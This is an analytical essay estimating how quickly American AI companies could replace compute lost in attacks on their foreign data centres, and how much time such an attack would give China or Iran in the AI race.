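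Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). The lines that make Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPUv7 ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and at or above planned capacity by the end of that year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Customers have booked TSMC's newest generation of production through 2028, as well as all the capacity of an Arizona factory that TSMC had not started building. A new factory usually takes two to four years.

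Memory is also scarce. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate the market. High-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking ordinary memory dies, needs three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and the head of SK Hynix has said the shortage could last until 2030. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

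The stage of chip production that most limits supply changes from year to year. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory were the bottlenecks in 2025, while logic dies were not. TSMC has since expanded its packaging capacity, and by May 2026 CNAS considered wafers and memory the tighter limits. Packaging could still hold back production. A packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million.

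An attack on data centres would leave these factories undamaged, but they would still lack spare capacity. Manufacturers also have reason to distrust a sudden rush of orders. In the shortage after the COVID-19 pandemic, buyers over-ordered to make sure they got enough, and manufacturers that expanded in response ended up with excess capacity and large losses. TSMC and the main memory makers then invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022. They are spending more now, but most of the new capacity will take years to build.

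### Taking another buyer's chips

A company that needs chips within weeks would have to take deliveries meant for someone else. Many supply commitments extend years ahead. By June 2026, Broadcom, which helps Google and OpenAI produce their own AI chips, had committed 1.3 gigawatts of capacity to OpenAI for 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. It also expected to supply Meta with 3 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and had agreed to give Anthropic access to another 5 gigawatts from 2027.

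A hyperscaler could replace destroyed chips by diverting its own orders, without any other buyer's consent. If the five hyperscalers receive 71% of new chips, matching their share of the existing stock, each gets nearly 100,000 H100-equivalents a week on average. One of them could replace the chips in Stargate UAE's first phase with less than three weeks of deliveries, but the sites that had expected those chips would open later or stay partly empty. A laboratory that rents its compute would first have to persuade a cloud company to divert chips, and its contract might not give it priority.

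Suppliers can also change which customers they serve first. When regulatory uncertainty stalled Nvidia's sales of H200 chips to China in March 2026, Nvidia switched the production capacity at TSMC to Rubin chips that American companies had ordered, CNAS reports. Broadcom has told analysts that it hopes to speed up deliveries of Google's chips to Anthropic and Google, according to SiliconANGLE. But a wafer takes months to become a packaged chip, so switching production capacity helps much later than redirecting finished chips.

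A supplier may not want to favour the company that lost its chips. TSMC has reserved capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it worries that demand for AI may not last. A company that cancelled orders after losing a building could also lose its place in the queue. Car makers cancelled chip orders early in the pandemic, and when their sales recovered, chip makers had already given the capacity to other customers.

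Government orders could override these preferences. The Defense Production Act of 1950 has allowed the US government to put orders it considers necessary for national defence ahead of others. Washington could use such powers on Nvidia, but not directly on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Washington can also refuse export licences. The rule that permits H200 sales to China already requires exporters to certify that they take no capacity from the American market. CNAS doubts that any company can credibly certify this, since chips for both markets depend on the same wafers, memory and packaging. After an attack, Washington could stop the sales on those grounds.

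These measures would help the company that lost its chips, but they might not help the United States. If Microsoft gets chips that Meta had ordered, the American total stays the same. The total recovers faster only if the chips come from foreign buyers, who receive few. The United States received 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, and American companies took part of the rest for their foreign sites. Excluding Huawei's chips, perhaps a tenth of world output went to non-American buyers.

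A tenth of output at the third-quarter rate is about 900,000 H100-equivalents every three months. To replace nearly 3 million, Washington would have to redirect that entire tenth for nine or ten months, or for six or seven if output kept growing. This would also take chips from allied governments and companies, including some in the host states.

Even without such measures, the lost chips would matter less over time. If US-controlled compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, an initial loss of 11% of the total would equal about 4.5% of what the total would otherwise have been a year later.

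### Buildings and electricity

Building a new data centre takes much longer than four weeks. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates the *time to power* for a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. This is the time from when a project has its main permits and a confirmed source of electricity to when its first chips run. It averages about 24 months in the United States, 22 in the UAE, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany.

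Build times vary widely between projects. The 147-megawatt first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had power after 13 months. The company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site there.

These averages exclude the search for land, early planning, and the period after the first chips start running. A 100-megawatt site needs roughly another year after that point to reach full capacity, so a new American site would take about three years from approval to full operation. The Emirati figure also excludes the effects of the war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues illustrate the possible effects with a delay of six months for a short war and a year for a long one, which would raise the UAE's time to power to 28 or 34 months.

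Rebuilding on the old site could be faster, because the owner would already have the land and perhaps a working grid connection. But the owner would still need electrical equipment, such as the large transformers that convert high-voltage power to a voltage the site can use. Buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer, and sometimes as long as five. Before the pandemic, the average wait was one year.

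Manufacturers build each large transformer to order and don't have enough skilled workers. North America imports most of its large transformers, so uncertainty about tariffs adds to the delay. An operator can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site with gas turbines. The Carnegie estimates already account for this because they average two cases, a site that uses turbines until its grid connection is ready and a site that waits for the grid.

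### Using buildings that are nearly ready

The company would not have to wait for a new building if it could put replacement chips in one that was almost finished. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so some buildings are always ready for them or soon will be. In Epoch AI's projections to 2030, the sites it tracks add an average of 560 megawatts a month. At that rate, they add 200 megawatts, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase, about every 11 days.

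The owners of these buildings also have plans for them, so the room for replacement chips depends on which is scarcer, chips or powered space. If chips are scarcer, some buildings will be partly empty, and losing a building will matter less than losing the chips inside it. If powered space is scarcer, chips will sit in warehouses, and an attacker who destroyed only the electrical equipment could do nearly as much damage as one who destroyed everything.

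The evidence from the first half of 2026 is mixed on whether chips or power is the tighter limit. CNAS argues that power was the usual limit in 2024 and 2025 and that chips became the tighter one in 2026. OpenAI's executives described the same change, and TSMC's chief executive said in April that chip supply would not meet demand until 2027. But Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, and a Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that "power rules everything right now".

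These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Carnegie model compares places to build, and a country that can supply power quickly has a large advantage even if chips are scarce worldwide. The limit also differs between companies, because one may have ordered too few chips and another too few buildings.

Chips were probably still a tighter limit than power overall in November 2026, though less clearly than in the spring. Rents for small groups of chips had fallen from their recent peak, and Google's chip deliveries had jumped in the third quarter. Meanwhile, Texas had stopped new grid connections while it audited its queue. If chip production catches up in 2027, as TSMC expects, power could become the main limit again.

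If foreign sites were attacked, data-centre space with power could also become scarcer than chips sooner. CNAS points out that executives who call chips the tightest limit are already counting on foreign data centres. Without those sites, companies would have to find room in the United States for the chips they had planned to install abroad.

### Paying for replacements

According to Epoch AI, Amazon's Indiana campus had cost about $35 billion when it had some 700,000 H100-equivalents, or $50,000 each. At that price, replacing Stargate UAE's first phase would cost about $13 billion, and replacing all the compute that American companies had abroad in mid-2026 would cost nearly $150 billion. The larger sum is about a fifth of the almost $700 billion that the five hyperscalers planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. They could pay it, but they would have to postpone other projects or borrow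 more.

Laboratories and smaller cloud companies depend more on lenders, who have lent very large sums. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom closed a first $35 billion round of financing in June for one gigawatt of Anthropic's capacity. Lenders might be more cautious about financing a replacement for a site that an enemy had just destroyed and could destroy again.

Insurance might not cover the loss, because many commercial policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for every $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a $13 billion site would cost $650 million, if insurers would sell that much cover. A small owner might therefore not rebuild in the same place.

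Owners who can afford to rebuild have a strong reason to do it quickly. In the Carnegie model, a fully operating 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, and a one-year delay costs its owner more than doubling the electricity price would. Owners would therefore pay much more than usual for generators, transformers and overtime to finish sooner.

### Recovery times for three kinds of damage

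The table gives rough recovery times, meaning the time until the company has as much compute running as before. These estimates combine the waiting times above with judgement.

| Damage | With spare equipment or priority | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply damaged, chips intact | 1 to 6 months | 2 years or more, unless the company moves the chips |
| Chips destroyed, spare powered space elsewhere | 2 to 6 months | 1 year or more |
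| Whole campus lost | 3 to 12 months, in a site elsewhere that is nearly finished | About 3 years in the United States, or 3 to 4 in the UAE |

If the power supply is destroyed but the chips survive, the recovery time varies widely because transformers can be slow to replace. An operator with a spare transformer or enough generators could restart part of the site within weeks. An operator who had to order a transformer might wait more than two years for it. Rather than leave working chips idle and losing value for that long, it would more likely move the servers to wherever it could find power, which could take several months and might require the host government's permission.

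If only the chips are lost, the company could redirect a shipment within weeks and then take one to several months to install it. A buyer without priority would probably have to wait until at least 2027 for supply to improve, and then compete with other waiting buyers.

After losing a whole campus, a hyperscaler could recover within a year by taking over space and deliveries from its other projects. It would regain its capacity from before the attack, but have less than if those projects had gone ahead as planned. The longer estimates apply to a company that has to build a new campus, and they assume it can build in peacetime. Even repairs can take much longer in a war. Amazon's two damaged Gulf regions are still disrupted after more than eight months.

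### If Taiwan or South Korea stopped producing

All these estimates assume that East Asia's chip factories keep running. According to Lawfare, nearly all leading AI chips come from Taiwan, and two of the three main memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean. If a war stopped production in Taiwan, there would soon be no deliveries to redirect. If it stopped production only in South Korea, TSMC could still make logic dies, but most would have no memory to go with them.

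Losing chip production would do much more damage than losing the foreign sites. At the production rate of the third quarter of 2026, three months without new chips would leave the world with 9 million fewer H100-equivalents, three times what American companies had abroad in mid-2026.

If chip factories stopped delivering, the surviving chips would also be harder to replace. If all the foreign sites were destroyed too, the loss would stay at about 11% of US-controlled compute until deliveries resumed, instead of shrinking to 4.5% in a year. Resuming deliveries could take two to four years if the factories were in ruins, or longer if their specialised machines were hard to replace. Meanwhile, companies would keep old chips running, as Meta has already decided to do at some of its older data centres because it cannot buy new servers fast enough.

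Powered space would become plentiful because buildings under construction would have no chips to put in them. American companies could then move servers home from countries that seemed likely to be attacked, but only if they owned the chips or had the owner's consent. This would be a problem at Stargate UAE if G42 owns the chips there.

The United States would have some production of its own. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that the country might keep its advantage in compute, partly because TSMC's factory in Arizona would still be working. That factory makes an older generation of chips than the one used for Rubin and TPUv7, and TSMC's second Arizona factory is due to start mass production only in the second half of 2027. Nearly all advanced AI chips are also packaged in Taiwan, so wafers from Arizona will not become finished AI chips in large numbers until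 companies can do enough packaging elsewhere.

A long disruption of shipping from the Gulf could also affect these factories, because Taiwan and South Korea import much of the gas they use to generate electricity and could run short. Epoch AI expects both governments to supply chip factories before other industrial customers, so the factories would more likely face higher costs than rationing. A war in the Gulf could therefore damage American data centres there and also make replacement chips more expensive to produce.

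China would suffer from a production shock too, and its economy might suffer more. A study published by Epoch AI in October 2026 estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and models both a Taiwan shock and a split between the two economies. Because the estimate covers chips in cars, phones and machinery as well as those in data centres, it gives Beijing a reason to fear a chip war but does not show how much AI compute each side would lose.

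*High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that China is becoming less vulnerable to a disruption in Taiwan while the United States remains exposed. It cites as evidence a DeepSeek model trained on 1,000 Huawei Ascend chips, but that is a very small cluster. If the chips were 910Cs, their combined rated speed was equal to that of about 770 H100s, according to Epoch AI's conversion.

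Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, about 3% of the total in Voronoi's figures. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A halt in South Korean memory production would therefore hurt Huawei as well.

If production outside China had stopped in mid-2026, American companies would have had about 26 million H100-equivalents and China about 3 million. Even at four times its output of late 2025, Huawei would have needed more than ten years to make up the difference. But the American lead would have stopped growing, and some in Beijing might consider that worth heavy economic losses. American export controls may have increased the temptation, because China has less reason to protect Taiwanese factories whose best chips it cannot buy. Lawfare suggests that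 the controls may be weakening the "silicon shield", the protection Taiwan is thought to get from the world's need for its chips.

In such a war, foreign-hosted compute would be worth far more than it is now. American companies had nearly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad in mid-2026, about as much as all the compute in China. Huawei would need more than five years to make that much at its late-2025 rate.

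## How much time would a rival gain?

An attack that destroyed every AI chip American companies have abroad would set their total compute back by about a month and a half. It would probably delay their best models by less, perhaps three weeks. Most estimates put China's best models six to nine months behind, so China would still be behind.

The setbacks given here are simple calculations, not published findings. They depend on the central estimate that 11% of US-controlled compute is abroad, and on assumptions about growth that could easily be wrong.

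### The setback in compute

As before, the setback in months is

*s* = 12 × ln(1 / (1 − *f*)) / ln *g*,

where *f* is the share destroyed and *g* is the annual growth factor. The best current value for *g* is about 2.5, although Epoch AI measures that growth in the capacity added each quarter, not in the whole stock. The two grow at nearly the same rate once growth has been steady for a few years. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest quarter's chips should make up about 20% of it. At the end of 2025 they made up about 22%, so the approximation is reasonable.

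The setback shrinks as new chips arrive. Suppose companies receive every chip they had already planned to buy, but never replace the ones they lost. If the stock before the attack was 1, it would have been *g*^*t* after *t* years, and it is now *g*^*t* − *f*. The remaining lag in months is

12 × ln(*g*^*t* / (*g*^*t* − *f*)) / ln *g*.

With *g* at 2.5, the formulas give these results:

| Share of compute destroyed | Setback at once (months) | After one year | After two years |
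|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (low estimate of the foreign share) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 11% (central estimate) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 18% (high estimate) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 37% | 6.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 |

An attacker would have to destroy 37% of US-controlled compute to set American frontier AI back six months, and 60% to set it back a year. Even the high estimate of the foreign-hosted share is only half of what the six-month setback requires, so an attack limited to foreign sites could not cause either setback.

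Slower growth would make the same attack more costly:

| Annual growth of compute | Setback from losing 11% (months) | The same, after one year | Setback from losing 20% (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 2-fold | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.9 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.9 |

If shortages of power or memory slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, losing all the foreign sites would set American developers back by more than three months at first and by more than two months a year later. An attacker would therefore gain more time after the current building boom than during it, if the foreign share stayed the same.

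These figures compare the size of the stock on particular days, but a research programme depends on the total computation it can do. If a programme uses a fixed share of American compute and should last a year, an attack that destroys 11% of the stock on the first day would delay it by a little over two weeks, assuming it bears its share of the loss. The delay is short because most of the programme's computation would have come from chips that arrived later in the year, which the attack could not reach.

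### When one laboratory loses half its compute

A single laboratory could lose a much larger share of its compute than the country as a whole. If its compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and it lost half, it would be set back nine months. If its deliveries continued, it would still be 2.9 months behind a year later.

If a site in Abu Dhabi supplied 19% of OpenAI's compute in 2028, and that compute was growing 2.5-fold a year, losing the site would set the company back 2.8 months. If OpenAI's compute only doubled each year, the site could supply 29%, and losing it would set the company back 5.9 months. The delay is longer with slower growth because the site would make up a larger share of OpenAI's compute and the company would take longer to replace what it lost.

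OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI, so its recovery would depend partly on its suppliers. It might also recover more slowly in a few years than now. Epoch AI expects the top laboratories' growth to depend more directly on world chip production as their share of compute rises.

Even a severe loss at OpenAI would do much less to American AI as a whole. At the end of 2025, half of OpenAI's compute was about 6% of what American companies owned, so losing it would set the country back about three and a half weeks. Crippling one leading American company would also not give China the lead, because the others would keep working. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described practically every leading Western laboratory, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, as ahead of the best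 Chinese model on one widely used index.

### From compute to capability

Losing a month and a half of compute growth could delay models by less than a month and a half, because better methods also drive progress and researchers would still know them after an attack on data centres.

A simple way to include this effect is to count *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better methods. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, the estimate CNAS uses, efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year. With hardware growing 2.5-fold a year, effective compute then grows about sevenfold a year. With *g* at 7, losing 11% of the chips causes a delay of only about 0.7 months, or three weeks, and losing 20% causes a delay of 1.4 months.

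That estimate assumes that methods keep improving at full speed, but researchers need compute to find better ones. If progress in methods instead slowed in proportion to the missing compute, an 11% loss would make methods improve 11% more slowly at first, and the pace would recover as new chips arrived. A year after the attack, American developers would still be about 0.7 months behind, compared with 0.3 months under the original assumption, because new chips would soon replace most of the missing hardware but not the research missed in the meantime. A proportional slowdown is probably too pessimistic, since researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

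Developers could avoid much of this by cutting other work instead of research. If frontier developers lost 11% of their compute, like everyone else, other users of US-controlled compute could replace all of that loss by giving up about 8% of what they had left, provided their chips were suitable.

AI-assisted research could make a delay matter more. If a laboratory uses its latest model to help design the next one, a late model also delays work on its successor, though this does not necessarily make the delay longer. If the laboratory's speed depends only on the models and compute it has, a three-week setback moves all later progress back by three weeks. But as progress speeds up, those three weeks amount to a larger difference in capability.

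At the current pace, nobody outside the laboratories could measure such a delay. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one measure, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a three-week delay equals 0.8 points, and a delay of a month and a half equals 1.8. The confidence interval for a single model, GPT-5.2, is wider than either, running from about 149 to 157.

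OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in 2026. In August it announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused other training of its most capable models, along with work in which the models used tools, and said it would resume when it was confident of its safeguards. For comparison, an attack would have to destroy about 3.5% of US-controlled compute to cause a two-week setback.

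American developers appear to have kept their lead despite both pauses, judging by the ranking that Tom's Hardware reported in November. But a pause is milder than an attack in that OpenAI kept its chips, so it could use them for other work and later resume at full speed. It is harsher in that OpenAI stopped some kinds of work completely, whereas a company that had lost a tenth of its chips could keep its most important work going. The pauses also affected only one company while its competitors carried on.

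### A simulation of much larger attacks

A published simulation of attacks on American and Chinese compute produces much longer delays, from about one to five years. It sets a target, the effective compute needed to train a superintelligent system, and calculates when each country would reach it with and without an attack that removes some compute. The delay is the difference between those two dates.

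The simulation takes hardware growth from a published forecast and each country's share of compute from Epoch AI's data and other estimates. In it, China starts with 14% of the world's compute and falls to 9% by the time of the attack as its access to foreign chips shrinks. In the simulation's model of software progress, compute drives improvements in methods, so destroying chips slows research as well as training. The sevenfold growth rate leaves out this effect on research.

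The simulation covers several scales of attack:

| Scale | What the attacker destroys | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50% to 90% of a country's compute, once | Little effect on the overall timeline |
| Minimal, chip supply | Factories that make and package advanced chips | Peak delay nearly ten times as long, but much less if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Both of the above | Similar peak delay, effective until later |
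| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | Much the longest delay |

In all of these cases, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by three years at most. Physical attacks in the simulation therefore delay a rival but don't stop it permanently. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about sabotage in general, arguing that mutual deterrence could hold back the most advanced systems for a while but is unlikely to halt progress for good.

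Destroying data centres has a surprisingly weak effect, but the simple formula implies a similar result. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, losing 90% of it causes an initial setback of 30 months. If deliveries continue, the lag falls to under six months after a year, because that year's deliveries are one and a half times the stock that existed before the loss.

The simulated delays of several years are therefore a poor guide to the effect of losing foreign-hosted compute. Even the smallest simulated attack on data centres destroys half of a country's compute, which is more than four times the share of American compute hosted abroad. The multi-year delays also depend mainly on lost chip production and repeated destruction. An attack on only the foreign sites would leave the chip factories and the main American campuses intact.

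The attacked country could also reallocate its surviving compute. In one version of the simulation, the government gives 90% of it to the leading laboratory, which uses it all for research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack. In the minimal attacks on chip supply, the laboratory can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. If the US government did the same after a loss of 11% of American compute, a leading laboratory as large as OpenAI was at the end of 2025 would have nearly seven times as much compute as before.

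Such a seizure seems unlikely after an attack on a few foreign sites. The losses would be small enough that the US government would not need anything so drastic, and the problem would mostly disappear within a year. A seizure would also shut down much of the cloud industry and many consumer products, and many of the chips would be too scattered for large training runs.

A more doubtful assumption is that companies keep building on schedule. Investors might hold back after an attack, and the simulation assumes that the government makes up any shortfall. If it did not, the loss of future chips could easily exceed the damage from the attack. If an attack destroyed all the foreign sites and reduced American deliveries by 10% for a year, American compute would be 1.4 months behind at the end of that year, compared with 0.6 months if deliveries had continued normally. If deliveries fell by 25%,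 the lag would be 2.8 months.

Investors refusing to fund foreign sites probably wouldn't alone cause a fall of 25%, since most new compute goes to the United States anyway. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan could, but then the lost production would cause most of the delay.

The simulation also depends more than the simple formula does on assumptions about software. It assumes that AI systems increasingly speed up the research that improves them, so progress becomes very fast near the end. Without that speedup, methods would improve more slowly and hardware would account for more of the progress. The delay to new models would then be closer to the full month and a half than to three weeks.

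### How far behind is China?

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models six to nine months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven months, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published one of the more detailed measurements. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. It used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is

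*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and compared the American and Chinese trends over time. On its scale, GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

DeepSeek's own tests suggested that its model was only about two months behind. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between that estimate and CAISI's. On one mathematics competition, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek 96%, both too close to the maximum to show much of a gap. On an unpublished programming test, the scores were 78% and 44%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the scores.

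The same problem affects claims that China has caught up. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index as saying that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October. These differences in test scores don't show how far behind China is in time, because when top models are already close to the maximum score, even a long delay may produce only a small difference.

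Gaps in months are also hard to measure, because companies release models at irregular intervals. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above or below it, or fit smooth trends to both countries. Each method gives a different lag. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. But the average difference on its index was 8 points, which would take almost seven months to gain at 14 points a year.

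China may be further behind in some areas than in general capability. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a leading Chinese model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. A state worried about military uses of AI may care more about this gap than about the gap in general capability.

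The overall gap could also be growing. Tom's Hardware suggests it may reach nine months, because new American rules have reduced Chinese access to rented chips and American laboratories have made their models harder to copy. It also reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu allegedly delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

### The gap in compute

China is much further behind in compute than in models. The US controls about 81% of the world's compute and China has 10%, a ratio of roughly eight to one. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at 16 to one. If its compute grew 2.5-fold a year, China would need 27 months to multiply it by eight and three years to multiply it by 16.

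Destroying all the American compute abroad would reduce the ratio from about 8 to about 7, and the 27 months to 26. China would gain none of the destroyed chips and would still have far less compute than the United States.

The gap in models is shorter than the gap in compute because methods also improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. With effective compute growing sevenfold a year, the formula gives 14 months, which is within that range.

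ChinaTalk's estimate is similar. It calculates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind American ones, instead of the actual six or seven, if Chinese developers could not follow American developers closely. ChinaTalk calls this close following "drafting", as in cycling. Chinese developers can train on the outputs of American models (*distillation*), adopt methods that American laboratories have proved, and learn from publications or stolen secrets.

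### Could China use the extra time?

An American delay would also slow Chinese developers to some extent, because they depend on learning from American models. If a new American model arrives three weeks late, they must wait three more weeks to learn from it. ChinaTalk argues that when American companies hold back finished models for safety tests, Chinese companies' access to new models to learn from is delayed by about the same number of months, so the balance might hardly change.

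The argument is weaker for an attack, because Chinese developers could use some of the time to study models that American companies have already released. The relative gain is then

setback × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the part of the delay that passes on to China. No source measures *p* for an attack. If it were one half, a three-week American delay would bring China about ten days closer.

China would also get no extra compute in those ten days. Its developers already use most of the good chips they can obtain, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

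ChinaTalk's analysis of a deliberate American slowdown supports the view that losing some compute would not end the American lead. It concludes that limiting how much compute laboratories may use would reduce the lead substantially but probably not end it. One reason is that each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last, so a modest loss of compute reduces capability only a little. The article argues that regulation is feasible, which may bias its conclusion, but the same relationship between compute and capability keeps the setback from losing foreign-hosted compute small.

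### When a short delay could be decisive

An attack that caused a three-week delay would hardly matter today, but it could change who leads if the American lead had shrunk to a month. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028, one in which the United States has a commanding lead and one in which Chinese developers are close to the frontier. In the second, a few weeks could determine who first develops an important capability. Anthropic uses these scenarios to argue for tighter export controls, which would also hurt its competitors, but the distinction is still useful.

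Deliberate slowing could create the same situation even if China did not catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead allows. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington seems able to say how large a lead would be enough. If American laboratories had already used six months of a six-and-a-half-month lead on safety work, a further three-week delay could put them behind. Drafting would reduce this risk, since China would have slowed somewhat too.

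Faster AI progress would not by itself make the attack more effective. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a crucial period in 2027 and 2028, when AI systems may begin to improve AI very quickly while Chinese chipmaking still lags. If progress became five times as fast, a three-week delay would equal 15 weeks of progress at today's pace, but China's six-month lag would also equal 30 months. The delay would still be only about a tenth of the lag, unless the attack also prevented the fast period from starting.

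The timing of a delay could matter more than its length if one laboratory was about to reach a decisive capability and depended heavily on a foreign site. Based on the estimates for OpenAI in 2028, an attacker could then delay that laboratory by several months. To benefit, the attacker would need to know which laboratory was ahead and what the site was being used for, and companies rarely publish either. The attacker would also have to reach the capability before the other American laboratories, which would be free to continue.

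A rival that mainly fears a loss of control over superintelligence might welcome a delay even if it slowed everyone, but three weeks would be very little time to solve a technical problem or negotiate a treaty.

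## Would an attack provoke more than it delays?

Destroying every foreign site might bring China only about ten days closer to the best American models, so even a mild American response could leave it further behind than before. China has a lot of AI compute to lose, and it needs foreign supplies to build more. Iran has no AI industry on that scale, so a threat to its compute or supplies would hardly restrain it.

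### What China could lose

American companies had nearly 3 million H100-equivalents abroad in mid-2026, about as many as there were in all of China. If the United States retaliated by destroying the same number of chips, China would have almost none left.

A much smaller loss of Chinese compute would cancel China's gain. If compute grows at the same rate in both countries, losing 11% of it would delay both equally. For China, that is about 350,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese developers learn from American models, so if half of an American delay passes on to them, a Chinese loss of about 6%, or 180,000 H100-equivalents, would be enough. American developers depend much less on Chinese models, so a Chinese delay would hardly slow them.

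Washington could do similar damage without force. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute in other countries. Losing all of it would set China back 2.9 months, nearly twice the American setback of 1.5 months. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute by Epoch AI's median estimate. Stricter customs enforcement would slow China further by letting fewer of them in, though the chips already there would keep running. Washington could also stop the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips and press its allies to withhold the memory that Huawei needs.

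These threats deter Beijing less if Washington carries them out before any attack. The export rule of 16 November already targets the rented chips. If it works, Beijing will have less to lose and less reason to hold back.

China would also have to consider military escalation. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They expect a missile strike on an American data centre to be even riskier. Nuclear retaliation for a strike on a data centre in Norway or Abu Dhabi seems very unlikely, but Chinese leaders would still be risking a war to delay American AI by days.

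### What Iran could lose

Iran will not overtake American laboratories, so it gains nothing in the race from delaying them. It also has little AI compute for the United States to destroy in return, and American export controls already deny it advanced chips. The United States would have to retaliate against other targets, such as Iran's armed forces, oil exports or nuclear programme. In 2026 the two countries were already at war when the drones hit Amazon's facilities, so the threat of retaliation had largely lost its effect.

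Iran also has allies who can attack for it. EnterpriseAM reported in October that the Houthis, the Iran-aligned movement in Yemen, had sharply increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia and forced the kingdom to postpone its main investment conference. Iran can deny responsibility more plausibly for an ally's attack than for its own, although the United States may hold it responsible anyway.

### Would the United States build faster?

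An attack might also push the United States to build more compute than it otherwise would. Suppose US-controlled compute would have grown from 1 to 2.5 in a year, with deliveries of 1.5. If an attack destroyed 0.11, deliveries of 1.61 would still bring the total to 2.5. Increasing that year's deliveries by about 7% would therefore make up the whole loss, and any larger increase would leave American developers with more compute than they would have had without the attack.

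More money alone could not produce that increase quickly, because the chip factories are already full. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the largest American technology companies' spending on compute clusters in 2026 at about $670 billion, or 2% of American GDP. To get 7% more chips within a year, American buyers would have to take a large part of what non-American buyers now receive, including some buyers in the host states the enemy had just attacked.

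Emergency powers could do more to speed up construction and power supply. In the Carnegie model, the United States would overtake the UAE as the best place for a data centre if American projects were finished nine months sooner. Local moratoriums, grid queues and permits cause much of the present delay, and an attack would give Washington a reason to override them. This would not help in the first year, but the benefit could last for many years.

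Companies would probably put more of their new capacity at home or in safer countries. A World Economic Forum analysis (2026) predicted that investment in AI campuses would move from the Middle East to places with better physical security. An attacker would then have fewer foreign sites to threaten, so a successful attack would be hard to repeat.

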